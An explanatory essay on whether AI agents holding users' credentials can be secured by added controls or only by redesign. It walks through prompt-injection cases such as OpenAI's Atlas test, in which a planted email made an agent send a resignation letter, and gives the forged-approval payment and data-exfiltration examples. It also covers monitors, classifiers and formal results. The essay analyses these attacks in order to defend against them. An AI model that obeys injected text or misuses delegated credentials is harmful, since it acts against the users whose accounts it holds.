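# Whether AI agents that hold a user's credentials can be made secure without redesigning them

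## Agents that hold credentials, and what "secure" can mean

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses its next action. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on nearly the same wording in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. A tool is any function outside the model, such as one that searches the web, queries a database, runs a command on a computer or sends an email.

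Many tools require a credential, which is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, an API key or an access token. Agents that hold a user's credentials can work in that user's accounts with little supervision while reading web pages, messages and documents that strangers can write. Some security researchers think this combination limits how secure an agent can ever be, while others think enough layers of ordinary controls reduce the danger to an acceptable level. The stakes are growing with the number of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 for one connection standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A rising share of those tools take actions.

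### The agent loop

An assistant might read a user's mail, manage their calendar, and hold standing tokens (ones that stay valid from one task to the next) for mail, payments and a source code repository. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, is roughly this kind of product.

The user types a request for a summary of the unread mail. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what happens next inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a mail assistant can run the same way:

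1. A program around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list unread messages".
3. The program carries out the call and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The program sends the longer prompt back to the model, which again produces an answer or another call.
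5. The loop ends when the model produces an answer for the user.

One request to an agent can set off hundreds of calls, but the model executes none of them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes the model as emitting a request that other code then runs. Ordinary software could therefore always refuse a call after step 2 and before step 3.

In step 3, the result of every call is added to the same prompt as the user's request, and in Codex each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Codex labels messages as coming from the system, the developer, the user or the assistant, in decreasing order of priority. But the model learned in training how much weight to give these labels, and nothing forces it to follow them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes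 this sort of separation as "probabilistic at best".

### How an agent gets access

The simplest way to give an agent access to a service is an API key, a secret string that the service issues to programs. Anyone who has the key can use it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised program, or from a call triggered by injected text. Keys usually give access to a whole account, and owners revoke them manually and irregularly.

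OAuth tokens grant narrower access. OAuth is the standard behind the screen where a user allows an app to see a calendar. When the user approves, the service gives the app a token, so the app never learns the password. Each token carries scopes, which list the kinds of operation it permits. A scope such as "email.send" does not restrict the recipient, the content or the task. OAuth is also a poor fit for many agents. According to *AI Identity* (2026), it assumes that a person consents on the spot and that one client connects directly to one server. Developers who apply it unmodified to agents end up reusing the user's own token or resorting to broad API keys.

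Companies also create service accounts, which belong to programs and not to people. For a nightly backup this works well, because the program does the same thing to the same files each time. An agent works out its calls as it goes, so its account needs permission for whatever the task might turn out to require. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, judges the traditional service account insufficient for agents. (WorkOS, which sells identity software, supported that paper.)

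Other agents skip programming interfaces and use websites as a person would. After a login, a site leaves a cookie in the browser and admits whoever presents it. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps the login away from the model. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that the user types the password into a form that goes straight to the browser. The cloud browser does not import saved passwords or sign-ins from the user's own browser, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. But the new session remains available for later tasks, and Notebookcheck notes that its cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or second factor. By contrast, Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes a button that imports saved logins from the user's browser. To the website, the agent appears to be the user, and South adds that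 agents of this type bypass the controls built around programming interfaces.

An agent can hold a credential, in the sense of being able to use it, even if the model never sees the secret. Some developers keep all secrets in a vault and give the agent only opaque references to them. This protects a token from theft but doesn't restrict how the agent uses it.

### A hostile email

Prompt injection is text that causes a model to act for the text's author and against the user's wishes. It is indirect when the agent encounters the text in material it reads while working. For example, a stranger sends the mail assistant's user an email containing a passage meant for the agent. When the user later asks for the summary, the program fetches the unread mail and adds it to the prompt. If the model treats the passage as an instruction, its next tool call does what the stranger wants, such as forwarding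 a contract. The program attaches the user's mail token to the call, and the mail service accepts the token and sends the contract. The attack doesn't require a stolen password or a flaw in the mail software.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a case. The company trained a model to find injections that work on the agent in its own Atlas browser. One injection was an email that the model planted in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, and never wrote the reply. OpenAI then used the discovery to harden the agent.

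An assistant asked to write an out-of-office reply can end up sending a resignation because it has ambient authority, meaning that its access applies to everything it does, whoever prompted the action. It can use the user's payment token while summarising newsletters just as it can when the user asks it to pay a bill. Security engineers know this as the confused deputy, an old problem in which a program is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

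The textbook remedy is least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its current task needs. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds that, for agents, someone should delegate that access explicitly and be able to audit it. Christodorescu and colleagues use an example to show why this is hard. A user asks a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a site for hosting code. The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box, but needs nothing else in the user's session. Nobody can write a policy granting only this access before the user types the task, and the next task needs a different policy. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions are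 hard to predict at deployment. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

A reference monitor enforces a policy from outside the agent by checking every action the agent tries to take against the policy. The agent cannot bypass or alter the monitor. An operating system works this way when it checks each program's request to open a file. For the mail assistant, the monitor would sit between steps 2 and 3 of the loop.

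### Why specialists call agents privileged identities

Identity specialists, who manage who may log in to what, call accounts and programs "privileged" if their credentials allow actions that could do serious harm if misused, such as deleting a company's backups. In 2025 and 2026 they began to apply the term to AI agents. Shastri (2025), in *Securing AI agents*, argued that agents are privileged because they combine elevated, standing access with unscripted decisions. Prince (2026), in *Why AI agents must be treated as privileged users*, quoted a product manager with the same view. Both were writing for companies that sell products for managing such access, CyberArk and Okta respectively, which is a reason for some caution about CyberArk's figure that 88% of organisations define privileged identities as human only.

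Public agencies have given similar advice. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The guidance lists privilege first among the risks specific to agents, and advises organisations to deploy agents in stages and limit them to low-risk tasks.

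The label changes what an administrator does. An administrator who treats the agent as an application checks that the software is genuine and that the user approved its scopes. South starts from this view, since an agent calling a service is technically a client like any other, and then lists where it fails. An administrator who treats the agent as an assistant lets it borrow the user's access, so the logs record its actions as the user's own. One who treats it as a privileged identity gives it its own account, a named owner, access that expires, and monitoring. This last approach improves accountability and can shrink the agent's reach, which is everything its credentials allow it to read, change, send or spend. But the hostile email could still hijack the agent, which would then forward the contract under its own valid identity.

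### Adding controls or changing the design

The attack needs all three parts of the mail assistant's core design. One model reads trusted and untrusted text together, so the stranger's email arrives in the same prompt as the user's request. The model has standing access to the user's accounts, so a hijacked step can use those accounts. The model also chooses its own actions, so the email can change what happens next. If ordinary code fixed the steps in advance and the model only wrote the summary, the email could at most spoil the summary.

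A retrofit control is a safeguard that developers add without changing this core design. A redesign removes or separates one of the three parts.

| Change | What it would mean for the mail assistant | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | A second program scans incoming mail for hidden instructions | Retrofit control |
| Training | The developer trains the model to ignore known attacks | Retrofit control |
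| Sandbox | The agent's commands run in an isolated space with few network connections | Retrofit control |
| Action policy | A monitor blocks certain payments or asks the user first | Retrofit control |
| Narrower token | The calendar token allows new entries but no deletions | Retrofit control |
| Separate planning | One component settles the steps from the user's request before another reads the mail | Redesign |
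| No standing access | The agent starts each task with no credentials and receives only what the request calls for | Redesign |
| Fixed workflow | Ordinary code chooses every action and the model only writes text | Redesign |

Real systems mix these approaches. OpenAI's update to Atlas combined fresh training with stronger safeguards around the model. The Codex sandbox covers the agent's own command tool but not tools that a user adds through MCP, which need their own protection. Among the research systems that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, CaMeL and FIDES are redesigns that write out a plan as code that other software can analyse. ceLLMate is a retrofit control that enforces its policies on the web traffic of unmodified browser agents.

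Some changes are hard to classify as either retrofit controls or redesigns. The vault described earlier is a retrofit control, because it hides the secret but leaves the agent's access in place. How to classify short-lived credentials, which both CyberArk and Okta recommend, depends on who decides when to issue them, since an agent that can obtain any credential by asking effectively has standing access. User confirmation is a retrofit control when it covers only payments. Requiring approval for every step is a redesign, because the agent no longer chooses its own actions, although South warns that people who face a flood of such requests start approving by reflex. Atlas has a setting, logged-out mode, that withholds the user's accounts from the agent, so by the definition above it is a redesign while it is on.

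### Three meanings of "secure"

In the strictest sense, a system is secure against a stated class of attack if every such attack fails. Ordinary computers can meet this standard. For example, a processor can block the execution of anything in a region of memory reserved for data, whoever put it there. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that a model can do the equivalent. A model that correctly denies 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit, and they call building a provable defence on such a model a challenging and "perhaps impossible" task. OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to be optimistic, concedes that prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging" and is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

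Those judgements concern the model, and a guarantee about a particular action is easier to obtain. A reference monitor that refuses payments to anyone outside a fixed list will do so even if an email has completely misled the model. But the guarantee covers only rules that someone can write in a form a program can check, which excludes a rule such as "send no email the user would regret".

"Secure" can also mean that some attacks succeed but the damage they can do is limited. Suppose the payment service accepts at most *n* payments on a token, each of at most *m*. The loss then cannot exceed *n* × *m*, so ten payments of at most $50 put $500 at risk. This calculation assumes nothing about the model. South recommends credentials that allow a set number of operations, so that the damage stays bounded even if they are revoked late. The damage from access to email is harder to limit this way,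 because one message may hold a lunch plan and the next a password reset code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product since withdrawn, describes an injection that seeks such a code, which may let an attacker into an account that the user never connected to the agent.

The third meaning is a risk low enough to accept. A rough measure is the expected yearly loss,

*R* = *a* × *p* × *L*,

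where *a* is the number of attacks in a year, *p* the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted) and *L* the average damage from a success. Any control that lowers one of these factors helps. The joint government guidance treats risk in this spirit when it recommends, in a passage that Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes, fitting agents to an organisation's existing "risk posture". OpenAI's stated aim of making attacks more difficult and costly belongs here too.

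The difficulty lies mostly in the attack success rate, *p*, because testers measure it against attacks they already have, and attackers adapt. Even if *p* stays constant, repeated attempts raise the risk. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is about 63% when *p* = 1% and *k* = 100. Willison concluded of OpenAI's layered defences for Atlas that if an attack is harder but still possible, someone will get through. An occasional success may be tolerable if the agent can reach only a calendar with little sensitive information, but not if it can reach a payroll account.

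Whether the mail assistant can be secure without a redesign may therefore depend on the token. For payments, a monitor and a spending cap could provide a guarantee and a limit on losses without changing the core design. For the repository, requiring a person to review every change before release could stop the agent from publishing hostile code alone, but it would not protect secrets in code the agent can already read. For mail, a strict rule on recipients could block the forwarded contract, but the assistant could not then answer anyone new. A user who wants it to write to new people has to rely on acceptable risk, which depends on how often attacks succeed and what the mailbox contains.

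## The argument that the design itself limits security

Some security researchers believe that agents with the core design have a security ceiling, a limit on how secure they can become however many retrofit controls their developers add. The case for this combines an operating-systems story from 1988, an account of how language models process text, and a theorem from 2026. It runs roughly as follows:

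1. An agent mixes authority from its user with text from other people, and nothing in its requests to a service shows whose wishes they serve.
2. The model has to infer from prose what someone wants and who is asking, and it has no firm boundary between instructions and data.
3. Any safeguard that relies on the model's judgement will therefore sometimes fail, and attackers can search for the failures.
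4. Better judgement does not help when a genuine request and a forged one look identical.
5. The agent's credentials turn a wrong decision into serious harm.

### Hardy's compiler

The confused deputy gets its name from an article by Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer. *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run its compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, in a statistics file in its own directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission and opened the file, and the compiler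 overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered and rejected several obvious repairs. Preventing the compiler from writing outside the customer's own directory would block customers who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Keeping debugging output out of the compiler's own directory would block anyone with legitimate access who wanted a file there. Protecting the billing file by name would require programmers to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code for debugging output was correct when programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the staff added the licence.

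He traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer who started it lent it the customer's own access, and the licence gave it access to its home directory. It needed the first for the debugging output and the second for the statistics. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler could not specify which authority to use. Engineers first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" before each request. The attempt to open the billing file would have failed under the customer's hat. Some applications soon needed more than two hats, though, and the patch covered only access to files.

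Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and gives its holder the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would hand over another, for a file the customer could already write to. Nobody could then direct the compiler's own authority at the billing file, because each request would carry exactly the authority it needed. (Hardy's employer, Key Logic, developed an operating system built on capabilities, so he had a commercial interest in the idea.)

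### Why an agent is harder to fix

Hardy's customer typed the name of the output file in a fixed place in a command. The designers knew that any text there was the customer's name for an output file, so they could swap it for a capability. A user of the mail assistant writes "sort out the roofer's invoice", and the model works out from that sentence, the inbox and perhaps some earlier conversations which invoice the user means, how much to pay and to which account. For the payment to carry its own authority, something has to turn the sentence into a capability. If the model does this after reading the mail, a stranger's text can affect which capability it asks for. Ordinary code could do it instead, but it would have to interpret prose.

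Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) tried to give agents capabilities anyway in *DelegateGuard*. A grant lists who may act, for what purpose, with which kinds of data, through which operations and towards which destinations. A monitor outside the model blocks any action outside the grant, and an agent that passes work to another agent can narrow the grant but not widen it. The grant comes from a trusted adapter, which in the prototype fills in templates. The system cannot repair a grant that is too broad, and it "does not infer intent from free text", so Hardy's remedy works here once something else has interpreted the user's request.

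Even with well-chosen permissions, an agent can leak data. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. An assistant allowed to reply to the user's roofer, for example, could include the user's bank statement in the reply.

AI agents also differ from traditional confused deputies in what they are confused about. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy problem as an agent using access that the user lacks. For example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent fetches them with its own access to the personnel database. Checking the employee's permissions before each action would prevent this. The same check would not stop the hostile email that makes the mail assistant forward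 a contract, because the user is allowed to forward it, even though they never asked the assistant to. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) write in *Silent Egress* that the ambiguity in traditional cases is about which principal (a party with its own authority) the deputy serves, while with agents it is about what the principal intended.

An agent that ignored everything strangers write would avoid the ambiguity but lose much of its value. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of one issue on GitLab. The agent opens the page, finds that the issue depends on another, and summarises both. Text by someone other than the user has changed what the agent does, and the user is probably pleased. The researchers argue that only the source of the text and the size of the change distinguish this from a prompt injection. Web browsers have a similar problem with third-party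 scripts, but a browser usually knows the address each script came from, whereas the source of an instruction to an agent is hard to establish. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the goal as an agent that infers helpful steps without inventing new authority, but concedes that the line is hard to draw when the user's intent is ambiguous.

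### One stream of tokens

Programmers have solved a problem that looks much like this one, called SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a library's website builds each query by pasting a visitor's search text into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL into the search box may then get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before the blank is filled, so it treats the visitor's text as a value, and nobody has to recognise malicious text.

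In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against expecting a fix for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. He argues that a database can keep commands and values apart because it processes them differently. A language model processes everything in the same way, as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) from which it predicts the next one. Developers can train the model to prioritize some text, or mark other text as data, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

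David C proposes viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, as Hardy did, but on this view they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack on a model. The conclusion that injection "may never be totally mitigated" is rightly hedged, because it rests on a description of the technology, not a measurement. Predicting tokens does not determine how reliably a model can learn to treat marked text as data.

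In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured something close to this. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the different labels that mark parts of a prompt as the user's words, a tool's output and so on, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage had. Since the passages were otherwise the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then relabelled the users' words in 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still gave the relabelled text a 76–88% probability of being the user's. The models' internal representation of who was speaking depended more on the style of the text than on its label.

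This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, injections succeeded 2% of the time when they registered as least like the user's words and 70% of the time when they registered as most like them. Ye and colleagues tested only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and they treat cleaner internal boundaries between sources as an open problem for model design and training. Their results are strong evidence that these models confuse sources, but not that every future model must.

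Two mathematical papers try to show that the problem is permanent. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at a model's internal representation of it. If the two are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

*P* = ½(1 − *d*),

where *d* is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. This distance is 0 if the sets have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap at all. With *d* = 0.98, for instance, the best possible classifier is wrong 1% of the time.

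The formula is standard statistics, so the argument depends on whether the representations overlap. For single words they clearly do, since "send" starts out with the same representation in a user's request and in a stranger's email. For the later stages, where the model has combined each word with its context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without deriving it. They also exclude systems in which something outside the model, such as a reference monitor, authorises tool calls. That exclusion is large, because developers can add a reference monitor as a retrofit control.

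*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Suppose a wrapper leaves all safe prompts unchanged, similar prompts stay similar after rewriting, and the space of possible prompts has no gaps. Then the wrapper must also leave unchanged at least one prompt exactly on the threshold between safe and unsafe, because safe prompts can come arbitrarily close to the threshold, and if they all pass through unchanged, so does the prompt they approach. A single borderline prompt is not much of a vulnerability, and showing that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe after rewriting requires a further condition. Real text is also discrete, and for a finite set of prompts the result is weaker. A wrapper that makes every prompt in the set safe must turn some different prompts into the same one, and so loses information.

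Researchers have begun to build the distinction between instructions and data into models. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes models trained to execute an instruction only when an explicit call refers to it by its identifier. Because the models learn this behaviour in training, it is still a tendency, without the certainty of a parameterised query. Other researchers have redesigned agents to keep trusted and untrusted data in separate components.

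### A probabilistic trusted computing base

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly, even under attack, for the system to be secure. For files on an ordinary computer, it includes the core of the operating system and its reference monitor. If the model's judgement is the only thing preventing a stranger's email from causing misuse of the user's mail token, the model is part of the trusted computing base too. Christodorescu and colleagues call such a base probabilistic, and compare relying on it to building memory protection on a hardware safeguard that works only some of the time.

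Even a small failure rate gives attackers something to exploit. Nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, although engineers can prove this for some conventional software. Models also compute with continuous quantities, so attackers can use optimisation to search for harmless-looking inputs that cause a violation. A model that errs on 1% of ordinary inputs may therefore err much more often on inputs found this way. Christodorescu and colleagues want guarantees that hold against worst-case attackers with unlimited computing power. Few users face such an attacker, so an agent that falls short of this standard is not necessarily too risky to use.

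The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which emails will make the agent take the wrong action. Calling this "probabilistic" is slightly misleading, because the difficulty would remain even if developers removed most of the randomness. They can do that by having the model always output its most likely next token, so that the same email nearly always produces the same action.

The premise also covers only decisions that depend on the model. For example, if a monitor restricts payments to a fixed list of payees, the model is not part of the trusted computing base for that rule.

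Perfect separation of instructions from data would block many injections, but Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that it would block them all. A model that acts on data has to let the data influence its actions. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the roofer's invoice, and a fraudster has sent a convincing copy with a different account number. The copy contains no instruction to the agent, but the agent pays the fraudster while doing what the user asked.

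### The Abdelnabi–Bagdasarian theorem

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) start from cases like this, where following orders correctly is not enough. They use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. In their view, an attack makes an inappropriate action look appropriate. They first posted the paper in May 2026, and the November 2026 version contains a formal statement of the trade-off that follows.

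The theorem uses these terms:

- A state *w* is the full truth about a situation, including facts the agent cannot see, such as who really wrote an email.
- A verification configuration *V* is the set of checks available to the agent, together with its budget for using them.
- The observation O_V(w) = (z_V(w), u_V(w)) is everything the agent has to go on when it decides, including its memory and the outputs of its tools. The part z_V(w) is verified evidence, and u_V(w) is the unverified rest.
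- The label ok(w, a) is 1 if action *a* is appropriate in state *w*, and 0 if it is not. The agent need not be able to see this label.
- The policy π_V(o, a) is the probability that the agent carries out *a* after observing *o*.

Now take two states, w⁺ and w⁻. The action is appropriate in w⁺, so ok(w⁺, a) = 1, and inappropriate in w⁻, so ok(w⁻, a) = 0. An attacker can produce the unverified part of w⁻ by changing only inputs under the attacker's control, and the verified evidence does not rule it out. Finally, the agent observes the same thing in both states: O_V(w⁺) = O_V(w⁻). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that for every such pair and every policy,

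π_V(O_V(w⁻), a) + (1 − π_V(O_V(w⁺), a)) = 1.

The first term is the chance that the agent carries out the attack. The second is the chance that it blocks the legitimate action.

In the proof, both states give the same observation, *o*. Let *p* be the probability that the agent acts on *o*. The agent carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one of the two errors has a probability of ½ or more. If the agent always responds to *o* in the same way, *p* is either 0 or 1, so one of the errors is certain.

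A corollary is that the agent faces the trade-off under any available configuration of checks if each one leaves at least one indistinguishable pair for some action.

### A genuine and a forged approval

Suppose the user tells the mail assistant to pay any invoice that her business partner, Tom, has approved. A supplier emails an invoice for $4,800, and quoted beneath it is a message in which Tom approves the payment. The assistant can check that the email came from the supplier's domain and that the invoice matches an open order, but it can't verify that Tom wrote the quoted message.

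| | Genuine approval (w⁺) | Forged approval (w⁻) |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the quoted message | Tom | The supplier |
| Verified evidence, z_V | Domain is right, invoice matches an order | The same |
| Unverified information, u_V | Tom's apparent approval | The same words |
| Is it appropriate to pay? | Yes | No |
| Chance that the assistant pays | *p* | *p* |
| Chance of an error | 1 − *p* | *p* |

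An assistant that always pays on a quoted approval falls for every such forgery, while one that never does blocks every genuine approval. If it pays 30% of the time, it falls for 30% of the forgeries and blocks 70% of the genuine approvals. Further training cannot improve this trade-off, because the two emails contain exactly the same information. In the same paper's experiments, forged messages of this general kind misled an email assistant in most scenarios.

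Real forgeries are often imperfect, and the formula that Pant and colleagues use also covers that case. If *d* is the total variation distance between what the agent observes in genuine cases and in forged ones, the two error rates add up to at least 1 − *d*. A perfect forgery has *d* = 0, which gives the theorem's total of 1. If the forger makes enough mistakes to raise *d* to 0.9, the error rates could add up to as little as 0.1, so a more perceptive model does help in that range.

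### What the theorem leaves open

The result depends on the existence of an indistinguishable pair, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they do not prove that one exists in every deployment. Their abstract goes further and suggests that an adversary can always construct a context in which a blocked flow looks legitimate. They support this with an informal argument that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. This argument is persuasive for a mailbox that accepts messages from anyone, but much less so for an agent that only reorders printer paper from a fixed catalogue when stock runs low.

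A verifier can make the verified evidence differ between the two states in a pair, so that the theorem no longer applies to them. For example, Tom could record his approvals in an accounting system that the assistant checks before paying. The attacker would then have to break into Tom's account or look for another action that lacks such a check. The assistant could also ask the user about each invoice, but this would take up some of the time she hoped to save.

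Nothing in the proof is specific to language models. A human bookkeeper with the same email and the same means of checking it would face the same trade-off, which is one reason a careful bookkeeper phones to confirm. Redesigned agents face it too. If developers rebuild the assistant so that no email can trigger a payment, they set *p* to 0, and the assistant blocks every genuine approval that arrives by email. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a redesign to a retrofit control. A security ceiling is supposed to result from the core design, but this limit results from missing information.

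It also does not account for every successful injection. In OpenAI's Atlas test, an injection led the agent to send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The agent could see the user's request, and it is hard to think of a realistic situation in which the same request and the same inbox would make a resignation appropriate, so it had enough information to refuse. The argument can explain this failure only by relying on the claim that models are confusable, which is supported by expert judgement and experiments but has no comparable proof.

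### The missing premise about reach

None of the premises so far is about credentials. An assistant with no access to payments may accept the forged approval, and no money would be lost. To show that bad decisions limit security, the argument also needs a premise about what the assistant can access.

David C argues that when a system calls tools based on a model's output, a prompt injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to those tools. This is a sound assumption for planning, although it overstates the danger when a monitor constrains individual calls.

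A simple calculation shows how much reach matters. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the approvals that look like Tom's are forged, that paying a forged one costs *L*, and that holding up a genuine one costs *B*. The expected cost per email is

*p* × *q* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × *B*.

The assistant does best to pay every time if *q* × *L* is smaller than (1 − *q*) × *B*, and never to pay if it is larger. Suppose one approval in a thousand is forged and a delay costs $20. If the payment token is limited to $4,800, paying risks at most $4.80 per email on average and refusing costs about $20, so the assistant should pay. If the token allows payments of $100,000 and forgers ask for the full amount, paying risks an average of $100 per email, so the assistant should refuse. The theorem applies equally in both cases, which differ only in the token's limit. In practice *q* would change too, since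 forgers will send more emails to an assistant that pays.

The argument therefore depends on a fairly demanding premise. The agent's credentials must allow an action whose misuse would cause more harm than the owner can accept. The agent must take this action without an independent check, based on evidence an attacker can imitate or a judgement an attacker can corrupt. And the user must need the legitimate version too much to give it up. Where all of this holds, the agent has a security ceiling for that action. Retrofit controls such as a spending cap or Tom's accounting system would lift it. The argument supports a ceiling for particular combinations of access and task, but not for every agent that holds credentials.

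The core design makes such combinations more common, because standing access puts the payment token within reach of anyone who can get text into a newsletter. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows what changes if that access is removed. It studies agents that choose a plan before reading anything untrusted, and compares each agent with a hypothetical copy that follows the same plan but never obeys injected text. An agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that its copy would not also leak.

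In one example, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the agent has her account number and a tool for fetching web pages. An injection in the email can make the agent send the number out as part of a web address. A monitor can prevent this by withdrawing the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. Dongol gives a machine-checked proof that any such plan is secure against these leaks if every tool an injection could use is withdrawn no later than the first untrusted read and stays withdrawn for the rest of the run. If the tools are withdrawn later, an agent that reads the email and then a secret can leak the secret before it loses them. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that when the model obeys does not depend on the secrets. Under those assumptions, the result holds even for a model that obeys every injection it reads.

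As a result, an agent that has to answer the email after reading it can no longer do so. Dongol's definition does not capture this loss, because the twin works under the same monitor and loses the tool too. The proof also covers only leaks, so it does not address a fraudulent payment that reveals nothing. It excludes agents that choose each call as they go, such as the mail assistant, because they have no fixed plan and so no twin for comparison.

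## The argument that layers of controls are enough

An agent that satisfies Dongol's conditions cannot answer an email after reading it, so few people would want one to manage their mail. Defenders of layered controls think users don't have to accept this restriction. No system with users is perfectly secure, and organisations use imperfect ones anyway. Fraudsters regularly deceive employees who hold passwords and company cards. Employers respond by limiting what each person can reach, watching for misuse and preparing to recover from it, and they accept the losses that remain. If an agent works within the same limits and is no easier to fool than the employee who would otherwise do the job, it adds no risk.

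This argument concedes that injections will sometimes succeed. It denies only that an occasional success makes an agent too dangerous to use.

### The comparison with employees

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a customer support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to the worker and others may make threats. The employer expects a few to get their way, so the employer uses software to cap the refunds a customer can receive and to flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask which controls a person in the agent's position would be subject to, and to build those.

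The comparison suits the injections OpenAI now encounters, which increasingly resemble social engineering. In one example from 2025, an email that reads like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring contains a request for an employee's details and a claim that the assistant is authorized to submit them. The email worked in half of the test runs. OpenAI thinks filters usually miss such attacks because they would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

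Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval with automated review. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews each of the coding agent's tool calls so the user does not have to. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one approval request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people let it run uninterrupted. The testers were also working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, though this probably does not explain the whole gap.

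In other ways, agents are riskier than employees. Copies of a model share weaknesses, so an email that hijacks one user's assistant may hijack thousands, whereas a story that fools one clerk may not fool the next. A fraudster can also subscribe to the same agent and practise on it in private, but can't rehearse on a clerk without arousing suspicion. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* adds that mistakes propagate faster when an agent acts autonomously. The support worker starts with a narrow job and a refund limit, while a personal assistant often starts with access to everything its user can reach. OpenAI's comparison is therefore a better defence of an agent with a refund limit than of one with access to the whole mailbox.

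### How layers combine

Suppose the mail assistant has three layers of protection: a filter on incoming mail, a model trained to resist injections, and a check on outgoing actions. Each misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of attacks. If they all fail on the same attacks, they still miss 10%, and the second and third layers have added nothing. The general formula is

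P(all three miss) = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃,

where *m*₁ is the first layer's miss rate, *m*₂ is the second layer's miss rate on attacks that got past the first, and *m*₃ is the third layer's miss rate on attacks that got past both. Testing each layer separately does not reveal *m*₂ or *m*₃. Combining figures from different studies is riskier still, since Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, warn that results for defences at different layers are not directly comparable.

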